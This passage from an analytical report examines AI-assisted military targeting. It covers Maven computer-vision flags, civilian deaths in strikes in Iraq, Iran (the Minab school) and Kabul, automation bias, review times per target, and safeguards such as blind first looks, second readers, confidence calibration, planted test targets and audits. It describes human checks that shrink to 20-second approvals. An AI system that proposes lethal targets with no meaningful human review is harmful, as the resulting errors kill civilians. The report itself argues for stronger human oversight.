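Even the military may be unable to tell whether a flagged item led to a strike. On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped identify "where there might be threats".

One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The military later accepted that it had unintentionally killed a civilian and sent his family a letter of condolence. Airwars and The Independent identified him in their joint investigation, *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), and asked Central Command whether AI had contributed to the error.

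A spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting, then added that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described. The second answer weakens the first, because finding no indication of AI means little if nobody kept records that would show its use.

If there was a flag, it may have been correct here too. The car could have been a legitimate target, with al-Rawi a bystander next to it. In that case, the useful detection would have been of al-Rawi, and the public doesn't know whether any person or program detected him.

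### Minab: a school in an old record

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Munitions experts identified the missile fragments as parts of a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that only the United States is known to have used in the war.

The US government has not formally accepted responsibility for the school strike in Iran. President Trump suggested that Iran was responsible. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the incident "correlated with a US strike". According to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, an independent investigation began in March, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. The Pentagon had not released the findings by 26 November, when *How Trump's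 Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reviewed the case for Newsweek.

The best-supported explanation is an outdated record. The school stood within the same walled compound as a Revolutionary Guard base and had once belonged to it, according to an Associated Press analysis published by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Satellite images reviewed by NPR show a wall separating the two by 2016. Airwars (2026) cites people briefed on the military's preliminary inquiry, who said officers drew up the coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data.

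An analyst recorded the change in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. The tool had no link to the official target database, and although other staff reviewed the building several times, nobody updated its entry there. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on typing by hand, and its replacement is years late.

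Three sources told CNN that senior officers ignored repeated, more general warnings to recheck old intelligence before using it, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The sources said that skipping this step contributed directly to the strike.

The UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran reported in September that the school building was the intended point of impact, and that neither a stray missile nor damage from the attack on the base next door explained the destruction. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the White House and the State Department rejected the findings. The mission's conclusion fits the outdated record, since officers who believed the building was military would have aimed at it.

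### Did object detection play any part?

No public evidence shows that a detector marked the school. For *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) interviewed former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who said the compound would have been a deliberate target, chosen in advance from a list that Central Command had built over decades. Human reviewers would have looked at it again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. They would normally have asked for computer vision to compare old and new images only if they noticed something odd. It is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison.

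Albergotti argues that AI would probably have avoided the mistake, because it could have compared more images and searched public information. The school had a website with photographs of its pupils, a local business listing and playground markings visible from space. Software that compares images over time could have detected the new walls and entrance, though an ordinary object detector would have been little help.

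The 2019 note weakens this argument. A person had already seen what the software was supposed to detect, but the information didn't reach the people choosing targets. A software-generated flag stored in the same disconnected tool wouldn't have reached them either.

Maven could have contributed to the strike without analyzing any images. The Maven Smart System can suggest and rank targets, and The Decoder reports that Claude, the Anthropic language model built into it, suggested roughly 1,000 on the first day. If the software picked the compound from the old list, it would have helped turn an outdated record into a strike. In an interview for Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute warned that chained algorithms pass their flaws on to one another. A wrong database entry can spread the same way, because each program treats it as fact.

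Accounts conflict on whether AI contributed to the strike on the school. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that Central Command's preliminary assessment found the school had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. But he also calls AI's role unclear and quotes officials who thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. O'Connor says press reports citing US officials blame over-reliance on AI as well as old intelligence and ignored warnings. Central Command declined to comment when reporters asked in March whether AI had been involved, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

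Palantir's general answer to criticism of its targeting software is that "there is always a human that makes the ultimate decision", as its head of UK and European operations told the BBC (Truthdig, *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death*). That may well be true of Minab, but it wouldn't have protected the school, because a person who checks a target against the same outdated record will approve it.

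### How many people died at Minab

| Source | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Press reports, March | At least 175 |
| Iranian state media | 168 |
| Minab County prosecutor, April | 156, including 120 students and 26 teachers |
| UN fact-finding mission, September | 156, by subtraction |
| Airwars, October | At least 157, including 123 children |

The UN figure is the mission's total of at least 178 civilians killed in two strikes, minus the 22 killed in the strike at Lamerd.

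The prosecutor corrected the death toll from 168 to 156 after DNA tests on victims whom relatives couldn't recognise. His total includes a six-month-old fetus. Airwars looked for independent sources for each name on the official list and gives a range of 157 to 168. The differences between these later counts are small and do little to explain what went wrong. The US military had not acknowledged any civilian deaths at Minab when Airwars last updated its record in October.

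### Kabul: would Maven have helped?

In August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a drone strike in Kabul destroyed a car that officials said was full of explosives. The New York Times found that the strike had instead killed ten members of one family. The people who watched the video misunderstood it without any flag from Maven.

A member of the Maven team later blamed Google, whose employees had protested the company's work on the project in 2018. He wrote on LinkedIn that the ten Afghans would still be alive if this resistance hadn't delayed the use of AI on drone video.

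The history Kraus gives makes the claim less convincing. Google's algorithms supported Maven in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. The team then kept using them, with another company maintaining them, until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. This interruption did come before the Kabul strike, but Apple's purchase was its immediate cause, and Maven had already been used in Afghanistan long enough to show whether it worked.

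Whether detection software could have helped also depends on which mistake was made. If nobody had noticed people near the car, a detector might have marked them in time, as Maven did with the shepherd in the Afghan video. But if the mistake was believing that the car held a bomb, a box labelled "car" would not have corrected it, and might even have helped the drone follow the wrong car.

The Pentagon could test the claim by running the software available in 2021 on the strike video. It would also have to run the software on recordings of strikes that went as planned, to see how often it raised a needless alarm. Nobody has published such a test.

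People were making similar mistakes before Maven. In December 2016, coalition forces watched a building in the Syrian city of Raqqa for six hours and wrongly concluded that the people there had weapons and tactical vests. The resulting strike killed at least seven civilians. Taking more time therefore doesn't guarantee a correct identification. In May 2017, coalition forces attacked a vehicle because it was driving fast, according to declassified documents reviewed by Airwars.

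### The USS Vincennes: a correct reading that people rejected

Rejecting a correct identification can be just as deadly. In July 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected what Kahn and colleagues call a correct identification by the ship's computer, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard.

O'Connor notes that later investigations blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel on a ship within range of enemy aircraft. Those conditions make the case a poor argument for simply trusting machines. A crew that expects an attack may look for signs of one and discount evidence against it. If the computer had wrongly labelled the airliner a fighter, the same crew would probably have accepted the label at once.

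The ship's computer also worked with radar and radio signals, so the case gives no evidence about how well software recognises objects in pictures. But it shows why telling people to be more sceptical of machines can't be enough. More doubt about the record might have saved the school at Minab, whereas the airliner's passengers needed the Vincennes crew to trust the computer more.

### How long each check can take

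Baptist News Global compares Maven's speed with that of older methods, though it is a distant source for military statistics. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a staff of 2,000 needed 45 minutes to take a target through the whole process. Maven's first test took more than 12 hours, but after four years and ten versions, a crew of 20 could match the 2003 staff. Whitworth, the former NGA director, has said that the 20 outperformed the 2,000, according to Airwars.

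Taken literally, the comparison means that staff time fell from 1,500 hours to 15. Some of the hours cut were surely drudgery. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference that commanders used to consult eight or nine separate systems, as Klare reports. But some of those 2,000 people may also have caught one another's mistakes, and nobody has said how many of the 1,485 hours cut had been spent checking.

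The next table converts the public figures for targets per day into time per target. An NGA official gave Manson the figures of fewer than 100, 1,000 and 5,000, and the Iran average comes from the White House's count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. The last column assumes that 20 people are on duty around the clock, do nothing but check targets and divide them equally.

| Pace | One person checks everything | Twenty people share the work |
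|---|---|---|
| 100 targets a day, the most without computer vision | 14 minutes | 4.8 hours |
| 342 a day, the average in Iran | 4 minutes | 84 minutes |
| 1,000 a day, with computer vision | 86 seconds | 29 minutes |
| 5,000 a day, with language models added | 17 seconds | 6 minutes |
| 1,000 decisions an hour | 3.6 seconds | 72 seconds |

The first day of the Iran war came close to the figure in the middle row, with more than 1,000 targets struck, although that total combines American and Israeli strikes. The bottom row is harder to interpret because Airwars presents 1,000 decisions an hour as something Maven can do now, whereas MeriTalk reported it as an Army goal. Many of those decisions would also be dismissals, which are quicker and less dangerous than approvals.

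A team can easily review 1,000 targets an hour if its checks are superficial. An Israeli intelligence source, quoted by Airwars, said he spent 20 seconds on each target proposed by Lavender, a program that picks out people by their apparent links to Hamas. He thought he added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". Six people working at that pace could review 1,000 targets an hour, but 50 would be needed if each check took three minutes.

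Averages like these can understate or overstate how long people had to review a target. Staff may have studied a fixed target for years before the war, and then the pace of the strikes is a poor measure of the care behind them. If several people must approve each target in turn, each has only part of the time shown. A moving vehicle near a raid may allow only a few seconds for review, whatever the daily total.

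The Minab strike suggests that time isn't always the main constraint. If 20 reviewers had spent the 48 hours before the war on 1,000 targets, they would have had almost an hour for each. Finding the school's website would have taken a minute or two, but they had no reason to look for it, because their record showed a naval base.

Speed makes each weakness in the process more harmful. If the pace rises from 100 targets a day to 1,000, the error rate has to fall to a tenth of what it was to keep the number of wrong strikes constant, and each person has a tenth of the time to check each target. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that software which combines so much of the intelligence makes it easy for "design flaws to lead to outsized problems".

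The pace may also be hard to sustain usefully. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. A command in that position must either slow down or approve weaker targets, and software that keeps proposing new targets makes the second choice easier.

### Did civilian deaths rise because of Maven?

Shabibi links the arrival of Maven with a rise in civilian deaths and finds no evidence for the claim that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The lack of evidence is the stronger point, because the rise in deaths may have other causes, such as changes in the number of strikes, the places attacked or the rules of engagement during the same years.

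Many things changed at once in the Iran war. In 2025, the Trump administration ended a 2022 Pentagon plan to reduce civilian harm, which had called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), more than a dozen current and former national security staff said the administration had also let lower-ranking officers authorise lethal force, widened the categories of targets and fired inspectors general. Any of these changes could have raised the death toll even if the software had no effect.

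The two sides may also be measuring different things. Suppose a command carries out 1,000 strikes a year and kills 20 civilians, then adopts new software, carries out 4,000 strikes the next year and kills 40. A critic could correctly say that civilian deaths doubled, and the software's maker could correctly say that deaths per strike halved. To judge whether the software increased or reduced civilian deaths, one would have to know how many of the extra 3,000 strikes happened only because the software made them possible.

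Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the US military's assessments of civilian harm and found that none examined the technology used to choose the target. If Central Command can't tell which of its own strikes used computer vision, nobody can compare strikes that began with a flagged item to those that didn't. Shabibi adds that militaries fielded many AI systems years before the public knew about them, so some strikes assumed to predate these systems may have happened after they were introduced.

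Official death counts differ widely from those of outside monitors, whether or not Maven was used, so a researcher's answer would depend on which source they relied on. The military rejected the claim from Barisha, so its figures don't include those two deaths as civilian harm. It accepted one death from the strikes of February 2024, while local reports put the number as high as three. In May 2026, Cooper told Congress that his staff had looked into 39 incidents in Iran described by The New York Times and found that only Minab matched an American strike.

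Supporters of the technology can cite little evidence beyond the shepherd video and the untested Kabul claim. Another Maven team member, who had witnessed a deadly friendly-fire incident in 2011, told Manson that "an algorithm would never have taken that shot" and that a machine can't be worse than a human. The public comparison of how well soldiers and Maven identified tanks contradicts his second claim, at least for the models of that time.

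A Google engineer who opposed the project complained that people always promise it will save lives but "don't really specify how". Kraus answers that software can save lives by spotting civilians and warning signs quickly, but he thinks the overall effect on civilian deaths is unclear, partly because a faster process may tempt commanders to order more strikes. His view seems the fairest reading of the evidence. A detector can protect people near a target only if someone has set it to look for them and is willing to cancel the strike.

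Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces seldom request such features and so don't get them. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing procedures can lead to the same error faster. He thinks checking afterwards whether a decision was right matters more than whether a person or a machine made it.

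## What keeps an analyst's judgement independent of the flag?

An analyst who approves flags is a useful check only if she could have reached a different answer. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, traces automation bias to the user, the technical design and the organisation, and gives a case study for each.

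Their case study of users is Tesla's driver assistance. The company's president tested it in 2016 and admitted he had driven past exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. In December 2023, after a series of crashes, Tesla recalled two million cars and added stronger warnings through a software update, but did not add training. Regulators opened a new investigation four months later.

The case study on design covers airliners, including the Boeing 737 Max. Boeing added software to the plane without explaining it properly to pilots, and 346 people died in two crashes. The case study on organisations compares two missile defence systems with similar automatic modes. The Army made automatic engagement the default for Patriot and trained crews with rote drills, while the Navy had several sailors identify each radar contact on its AEGIS ships. Patriot crews trusted the machine too much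 in 2003, and the crew of the Vincennes, an AEGIS ship, trusted it too little.

These cases show that safeguards can fail at every level. Measuring how much a safeguard helps requires trials, and most of these took place in hospitals and laboratories.

### Looking before the flag appears

One safeguard is to hide the flags until the analyst has searched the image and recorded what she sees. With no boxes to draw her eye, she searches the whole picture, which reduces errors of omission. She also names each object before reading the machine's label, which reduces errors of commission. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a talk on nuclear safety reviews, Stein (2026) argues that routinely seeing AI output first changes reviewers' judgement in ways they can hardly notice.

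The largest test of something similar comes from breast screening. The PRAIM study (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed about 463,000 women in Germany. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert then showed her where to look. The 3,959 alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one for every 19 alerts. The radiologists weren't fully independent, because the software had already labelled some images as clearly normal. The study also wasn't randomised, but it shows that a flag can still be useful after a person has made up her mind.

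Judging an image before seeing the AI's advice can also make people stubborn. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with AI advice. Those who gave a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

Ten seconds of unaided search per image would add almost three hours to a batch of 1,000. That may be acceptable for stored imagery, but an analyst watching a live raid can't wait that long for a warning. As a compromise, the system could show the box at once and hide the label until the analyst has named the object. This would take a few seconds and could reduce errors of commission, but it wouldn't help the analyst find objects the system hasn't boxed.

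### A second reader

European screening programmes commonly have two radiologists read each mammogram. An agency could likewise have two analysts review each flagged image, as long as the second doesn't know the machine's output or the first analyst's decision.

In the earlier example of a 10,000-square-kilometre search, analysts accepted 95 correct flags and 80 false ones. Suppose a second analyst reviews those 175 objects without seeing their labels and also accepts 95% of the real vehicles and 8% of the false ones. The final report would contain about 90 real vehicles and six false ones. At 20 seconds each, the second review takes about an hour, compared with six hours for the first.

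This assumes that the two analysts make independent mistakes. A water tanker that looks a lot like a launcher may fool both of them, so the real improvement would be smaller. The second analyst may also guess that everything she receives has already passed one check. Mixing in some rejected and unflagged objects would make that guess less useful.

A second reader who sees only accepted flags can't find objects the machine missed. She has to search the full images to find those objects, which roughly doubles the work. This makes sense for a small area where a miss would have very serious consequences, such as the route of a convoy.

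### Showing confidence in numbers or words

A plain box looks the same whether the detector's score is 0.51 or 0.99. Showing the score as a colour, number or word could help the analyst decide which flags need a closer look. This takes almost no extra time, and it could make the analyst less likely to accept weak flags or reject strong ones.

The evidence that confidence scores help is modest. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that the scores helped participants judge when to trust an AI's predictions of people's incomes, but didn't make the decisions they reached with the AI more accurate. If people and the software struggle with the same cases, knowing that the software is unsure doesn't give people the answer. Analysts may do better, since they can zoom in or ask for another image.

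Badly calibrated confidence scores can also do harm. The Air Force's experimental missile detector gave confidence scores of about 90% but was only about 25% accurate, so displaying those scores would have encouraged analysts to accept its mistakes.

Translating scores into words can mislead analysts in the same way. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for American intelligence analysis, defines "likely" as 55% to 80% and "very likely" as 80% to 95%. In the earlier example where real objects became much rarer, only one in 250 boxes with a score of 0.8 was correct, or 0.4%. That is below even the directive's lowest range, "almost no chance" (1% to 5%), although the score seems to fall on the boundary between "likely" and "very likely". Someone has to check the scores against recent labelled imagery from the same region and sensor before a display turns them into words.

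### When explanations help and when they mislead

Developers can also show why a detector raised a flag, for example by highlighting the pixels that influenced it most. This is meant to expose errors of commission. If the highlighted pixels are on a shadow beside the truck, the analyst has a reason to doubt the label.

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether it helps to show people evidence against a system's recommendation. Ziadeh and Knoche describe studies in which people who saw such evidence considered the recommendation for longer and trusted the system more. In other studies, the evidence only added to people's mental workload. Results are also mixed for model cards, which describe a model's training data, known biases and intended use. One study found that they reduced automation bias, and others found no effect. This matters in practice because the NGA's accreditation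 scheme uses a standard model card.

Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Prinster and colleagues (2024) tested 220 doctors on chest X-rays with AI advice. When the advice was right, doctors who saw the relevant area highlighted were correct about 93% of the time, compared with 85% for those who got a more general explanation. When the advice was wrong, both groups were correct only about a quarter of the time, so highlighting gave no measurable protection against bad advice.

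Letting analysts adjust the system risks what Ziadeh and Knoche describe as "customisation bias", in which people trust an output too much because they helped to shape it. An analyst who chose the search terms and the threshold may feel that the resulting flags are partly her own findings.

Explanations also take time to read. According to Ziadeh and Knoche, overloaded users either accept whatever the system recommends or stop using it, and nobody yet knows why they do one rather than the other. An older picture of the same place may be more useful than a heat map, because the analyst can compare it with the new one without understanding the detector.

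### Planted targets

Airport X-ray machines sometimes insert a picture of a gun or a bomb into the image of a real bag, a technique called threat image projection. Whether the screener reports the item or misses it, she learns at once that it was a test. The technique measures how well screeners search and makes targets a little less rare.

Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found in laboratory searches that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, made people more willing to report a target when targets became rare again. They also raised more false alarms, so part of the benefit came from a looser criterion.

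The most useful target to plant for analysts would be a vehicle with no box around it. If an analyst finds 20 of 50 such vehicles, her success rate on unflagged objects is 40%, give or take about 14 percentage points. This rate is u in the formula for team recall. With the other numbers used there, the detector would need a recall of at least 55% to beat a person searching alone. At 20 seconds per image, the test takes about 17 minutes, which an agency could spread over a month.

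Planted targets must look real, or analysts will learn to spot the editing instead of real targets. They must also never reach anyone planning a strike. Inserting a fake gunman into live video during a raid would be reckless, so the method suits stored imagery and training recordings.

### Limits on flags, and a second source

Too many flags can make an analyst miss an important one. Kahn and colleagues recount in their Georgetown report that when Air France Flight 447 stalled over the Atlantic in 2009, so many warnings went off that the pilots struggled to recognise what was happening. Limiting flags per hour protects the analyst's attention, so she is less likely to ignore correct flags or accept wrong ones in a hurry.

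If each flag takes 20 seconds and an analyst needs half her time to search for herself, the limit is 90 flags an hour. Any flag above the limit has to wait, which in live video often means a missed detection. The evidence for a limit is indirect. In the simulated chemical plant described earlier, people went back to ignoring alarms when their workload rose, but that experiment didn't test a cap.

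Requiring a second source before action guards against errors of commission. According to ExecutiveGov (2025), former NGA director Whitworth acknowledged that a threat the models predict needs some corroboration before anyone briefs a combatant commander or the president.

Suppose a radar satellite confirms 80% of real vehicles and 5% of false ones. Of the 95 real and 80 false vehicles that analysts accepted, it would confirm 76 real and four false. Real vehicles would make up 95% of those confirmed, up from 54% of those accepted, but 19 real vehicles would remain unconfirmed. The radar image may also take hours to arrive, by which time a launcher could have moved.

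The second source must be able to contradict the first. If decoys also fool the radar, and the radar confirms half of the false vehicles, only about 66% of the confirmed vehicles are real. Two documents that copied the same database entry, such as the outdated one for the school at Minab, count as one source.

### Training on known failures

Telling people that a machine makes mistakes has little effect. In the Sandia experiments, people specifically warned about missed targets still found less than a third of the targets the machine missed.

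Letting people experience the mistakes seems to work better. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) gave 24 people an aid for diagnosing faults in a simulated plant. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, although this didn't remove the risk entirely. Analysts could similarly spend an afternoon reviewing their own detector's worst results, such as water tankers it labelled as launchers and vehicles it missed under trees.

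General education about AI is less reliable. The West Point cadets made fewer errors than civilians, but the experiment couldn't show that their AI courses were the reason. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training worked through written cases with a chatbot. Those who received some wrong advice scored about 73%, compared with 85% for those who received only correct advice. The size of the effect may differ for imagery, but the training clearly didn't stop wrong advice from lowering the doctors' scores.

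*Want to join NGA?* (Novelly, 2026) reports that even the agency's current staff are getting new training. Any such training needs frequent updates, because retraining a detector changes the mistakes it makes. An analyst who has learned that a detector confuses rocks with buildings may keep looking for that error after the developers have fixed it and introduced another. The Georgetown report recommends qualification standards for users, and an agency could require a short requalification after each major update to the detector.

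Training also has to cover what to do when in doubt, because doubting the machine doesn't protect anyone if the default response is to fire. A 1991 Navy manual quoted in the Georgetown report warned AEGIS crews that their friend-or-foe equipment might be faulty, but told them to treat a contact as an enemy if time was short and they couldn't get the correct reply.

### Auditing what nobody flagged

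All the safeguards so far depend on someone looking at the right part of the imagery. Auditing unflagged imagery tests whether the detector is missing things where nobody looks.

Suppose an agency divides the 10,000 square kilometres into a million tiles, each 100 metres wide. An auditor searches 300 randomly chosen unflagged tiles and finds no vehicles. If one tile in a hundred contained a vehicle, the chance of a clean sample would be

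0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If an analyst checks 300 randomly chosen unflagged tiles and finds no vehicles, she can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of all the unflagged tiles contain a missed vehicle. This upper limit is approximately 3 ÷ n, where n is the number of tiles checked, all of them clean.

Even so, 1% of a million tiles is 10,000 missed vehicles. The 1% also differs from the detector's miss rate, which is the share of real vehicles it fails to flag. In this example, the detector missed 100 of the 200 vehicles at the high threshold, but only about one unflagged tile in 10,000 contained a missed vehicle. A random sample of 300 unflagged tiles would contain no missed vehicles 97% of the time, so the agency would almost certainly pass the detector.

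Enlarging the random sample improves the estimate slowly. To show that fewer than 100 tiles contain a missed vehicle, the auditor would need to check about 30,000 randomly chosen tiles and find no missed vehicles in any of them. At three minutes per square kilometre, that would take 15 hours, and she still couldn't rule out a recall of only slightly more than half.

Sampling is much more efficient where missed vehicles are likely to be, such as along tracks, under tree lines and near vehicles that the detector found. Suppose 20,000 tiles fit that description and contain 80 of the 100 missed vehicles. A sample of 1,500 of these tiles would take 45 minutes to review and contain six missed vehicles on average, compared with 0.15 in a sample of the same size from the whole area.

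If the auditor finds six, she can estimate that there are about 80 in the likely places, although the true number could be from about 30 to 170. This estimate is rough, but it is enough to show that the detector has a serious problem.

She should choose tiles at random within the likely places, or she can't extrapolate from the sample to the rest of those places. She should also keep a smaller sample from everywhere else, because an enemy who knows where analysts look will hide vehicles outside those places. Detections just below the threshold are worth sampling too. In the example, lowering the threshold turned up 60 more vehicles among about 99,000 extra flags, so a location flagged only at the lower threshold was roughly six times as likely as a random tile to contain a missed vehicle.

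The auditor can miss vehicles too, especially when almost every tile is empty. If she finds only 70% of them, a sample of 300 tiles in which she finds none supports a limit of about 1.4% instead of 1%. Planting a few vehicles in the sample would help measure how many she misses.

### What the rules require

Directive 203 requires analysts to explain the uncertainty in their main judgements and to describe the quality of the sources and methods behind them. It also requires them to separate how likely an event is from how confident they are in the evidence. An analyst who writes "very likely a launcher" because the detector scored the box 0.9 hasn't met that standard unless she knows how often detections with that score are correct.

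The directive covers intelligence products, but many flags now go straight to the people planning operations. Manson told Hendrix that much of Colonel Cukor's fight was to bypass the intelligence side and deliver AI directly to operations, and that the Maven Smart System is the result. A targeting officer who clicks on a dot may never see an intelligence report that meets the directive's standards.

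The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09 (2012, updated in 2023), requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve every strike, though people often read it that way. American officials have described "appropriate" as a flexible term. A commander might exercise judgement by deciding where, when and against what kind of target a weapon may operate, and then let it select individual targets. The directive concerns weapon systems, so it has little bearing on software that recommends a target to a person.

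A provision of the 2023 Political Declaration on military AI, quoted in Kahn and colleagues' West Point paper, urges states to train people who use or approve military AI, so that they understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the declaration by October 2024, but it isn't legally binding. A provisional United Nations text on autonomous weapons from May 2025 also calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias".

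None of these texts sets a minimum time per decision, limits flags or requires an audit. Commands have to work out these details themselves, and they may not treat policy as binding. Manson told Hendrix that Cukor insisted on obeying the law but minded less about breaking policy when his team was getting its software past security and process checks in Somalia.

The main change in 2026 was Feinberg's order to move Maven to the Pentagon's AI office. Before that, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the AI office paid for the Maven Smart System's licences and managed its text functions, while the NGA produced the computer vision models. It is unclear whether the NGA's safeguards, such as its product labels, will carry over.

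In May, NGA director Bredenkamp said the agency was finalising a framework for becoming "an AI first organization", which would also cover how it governs AI. She promised that people would "remain in the loop on decisions that matter the most", according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026). How much this protects analysts' judgement depends largely on which decisions the framework puts in that group.

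### Reports that no analyst has touched

Some products already reach readers without an analyst's involvement. In June 2025 Whitworth announced that the NGA had begun putting a standard border around them that reads "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports that the border includes a matrix showing whether a machine analysed the image, distributed the product, or both. Software fills in the matrix. The agency wouldn't release a picture of the border or its full text.

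Whitworth wanted commanders, the defense secretary and the president to know when nobody had checked a product, so they could ask questions. The label is easy to add and takes almost no time to read. It could reduce errors of commission by removing the false impression that an analyst has approved the contents. But it doesn't show how often machine-made products are wrong, and readers may stop noticing the border if most products eventually carry it.

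In September 2025 Politico reported that Whitworth expected Maven to begin sending "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence to combatant commanders by June 2026, using large language models. He left the agency two months later. It is unclear whether the NGA met that date, and Breaking Defense's account of Bredenkamp's speech in May doesn't mention the plan.

Whitworth himself saw limits to it and called for "AI humility" in targeting, warning and the safety of navigation, where he thought a person might need to double-check a model's output. These exceptions are sensible, but they are hard to enforce once a product has left the agency. A commander could receive an unchecked list of vehicles for general awareness and use it the next day to choose targets.

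### Does checking throw away the speed?

Agencies adopted flags because they had more imagery than people could search. Bredenkamp (2026), in *LTG Bredenkamp Witness Statement*, called AI tools for processing this imagery "a national security imperative". If every flag needs a first look, a second reader and another sensor, analysts may cover less ground than before. Delay can also kill people, for example if a launcher fires while someone waits for a radar image.

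The objection is strong when an agency applies the same thorough check to every flag. In the example, an analyst who spends 20 seconds on each of the 1,100 flags finishes in about six hours and accepts 95 real vehicles. If she had to spend three minutes on each, she would get through only 160 flags in an eight-hour shift, about 15 of them real vehicles.

But the amount of checking can depend on the cost of a mistake. A check is worth making when

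chance that it catches a mistake × cost of the mistake > cost of the time

If a three-minute check catches one mistake in every 50 flags, analysts spend two and a half hours checking for each mistake they catch. That time is well worth spending to prevent a strike on a school bus, but not to correct one entry in a vehicle count.

So the analyst could spend 20 seconds on every flag, and a second reader could spend an hour in total on the 175 she accepts. An auditor could spend 45 minutes on likely places. If commanders want to strike ten of the vehicles, a team could spend half an hour on each, looking for evidence that the identification is wrong. This would take about 13 hours, compared with 550 hours if every flag got half an hour.

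Breast screening offers good evidence that the number of human checks can vary with risk. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, AI software rated the risk in each mammogram. One radiologist read most of the images, and two read those with the highest risk. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every image without AI. In results published in 2025, radiologists using the software detected 29% more cancers and did 44% less reading. Follow-up results in 2026 showed no increase in cancers that appeared between screenings, with 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the comparison group.

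The trial doesn't show that the same savings are safe in intelligence work. The software rated images similar to those it had learned from, and tumours aren't deliberately disguised, as surveillance targets can be. The hospitals could also count the cancers that everyone had missed, because the women later became ill. An agency that gives low-scoring images less attention has no such follow-up, so it needs the audit of unflagged material even more than a hospital does.

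The heavier checks also have to happen when someone proposes to act on a flag. An analyst sorting a backlog may look at a flag for 20 seconds, and months later the flagged object may turn up on a target list, where it can easily pass for a confirmed identification. The Maven Smart System could require a new check whenever someone nominates such an object as a target, and show who last looked at the image and when.

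When a vehicle moves towards troops during a raid, there is no time for most of this. The commander has to rely on earlier preparation, including the testing of the detector and the analyst's training, and on the rules about whether troops may fire at an unidentified vehicle.
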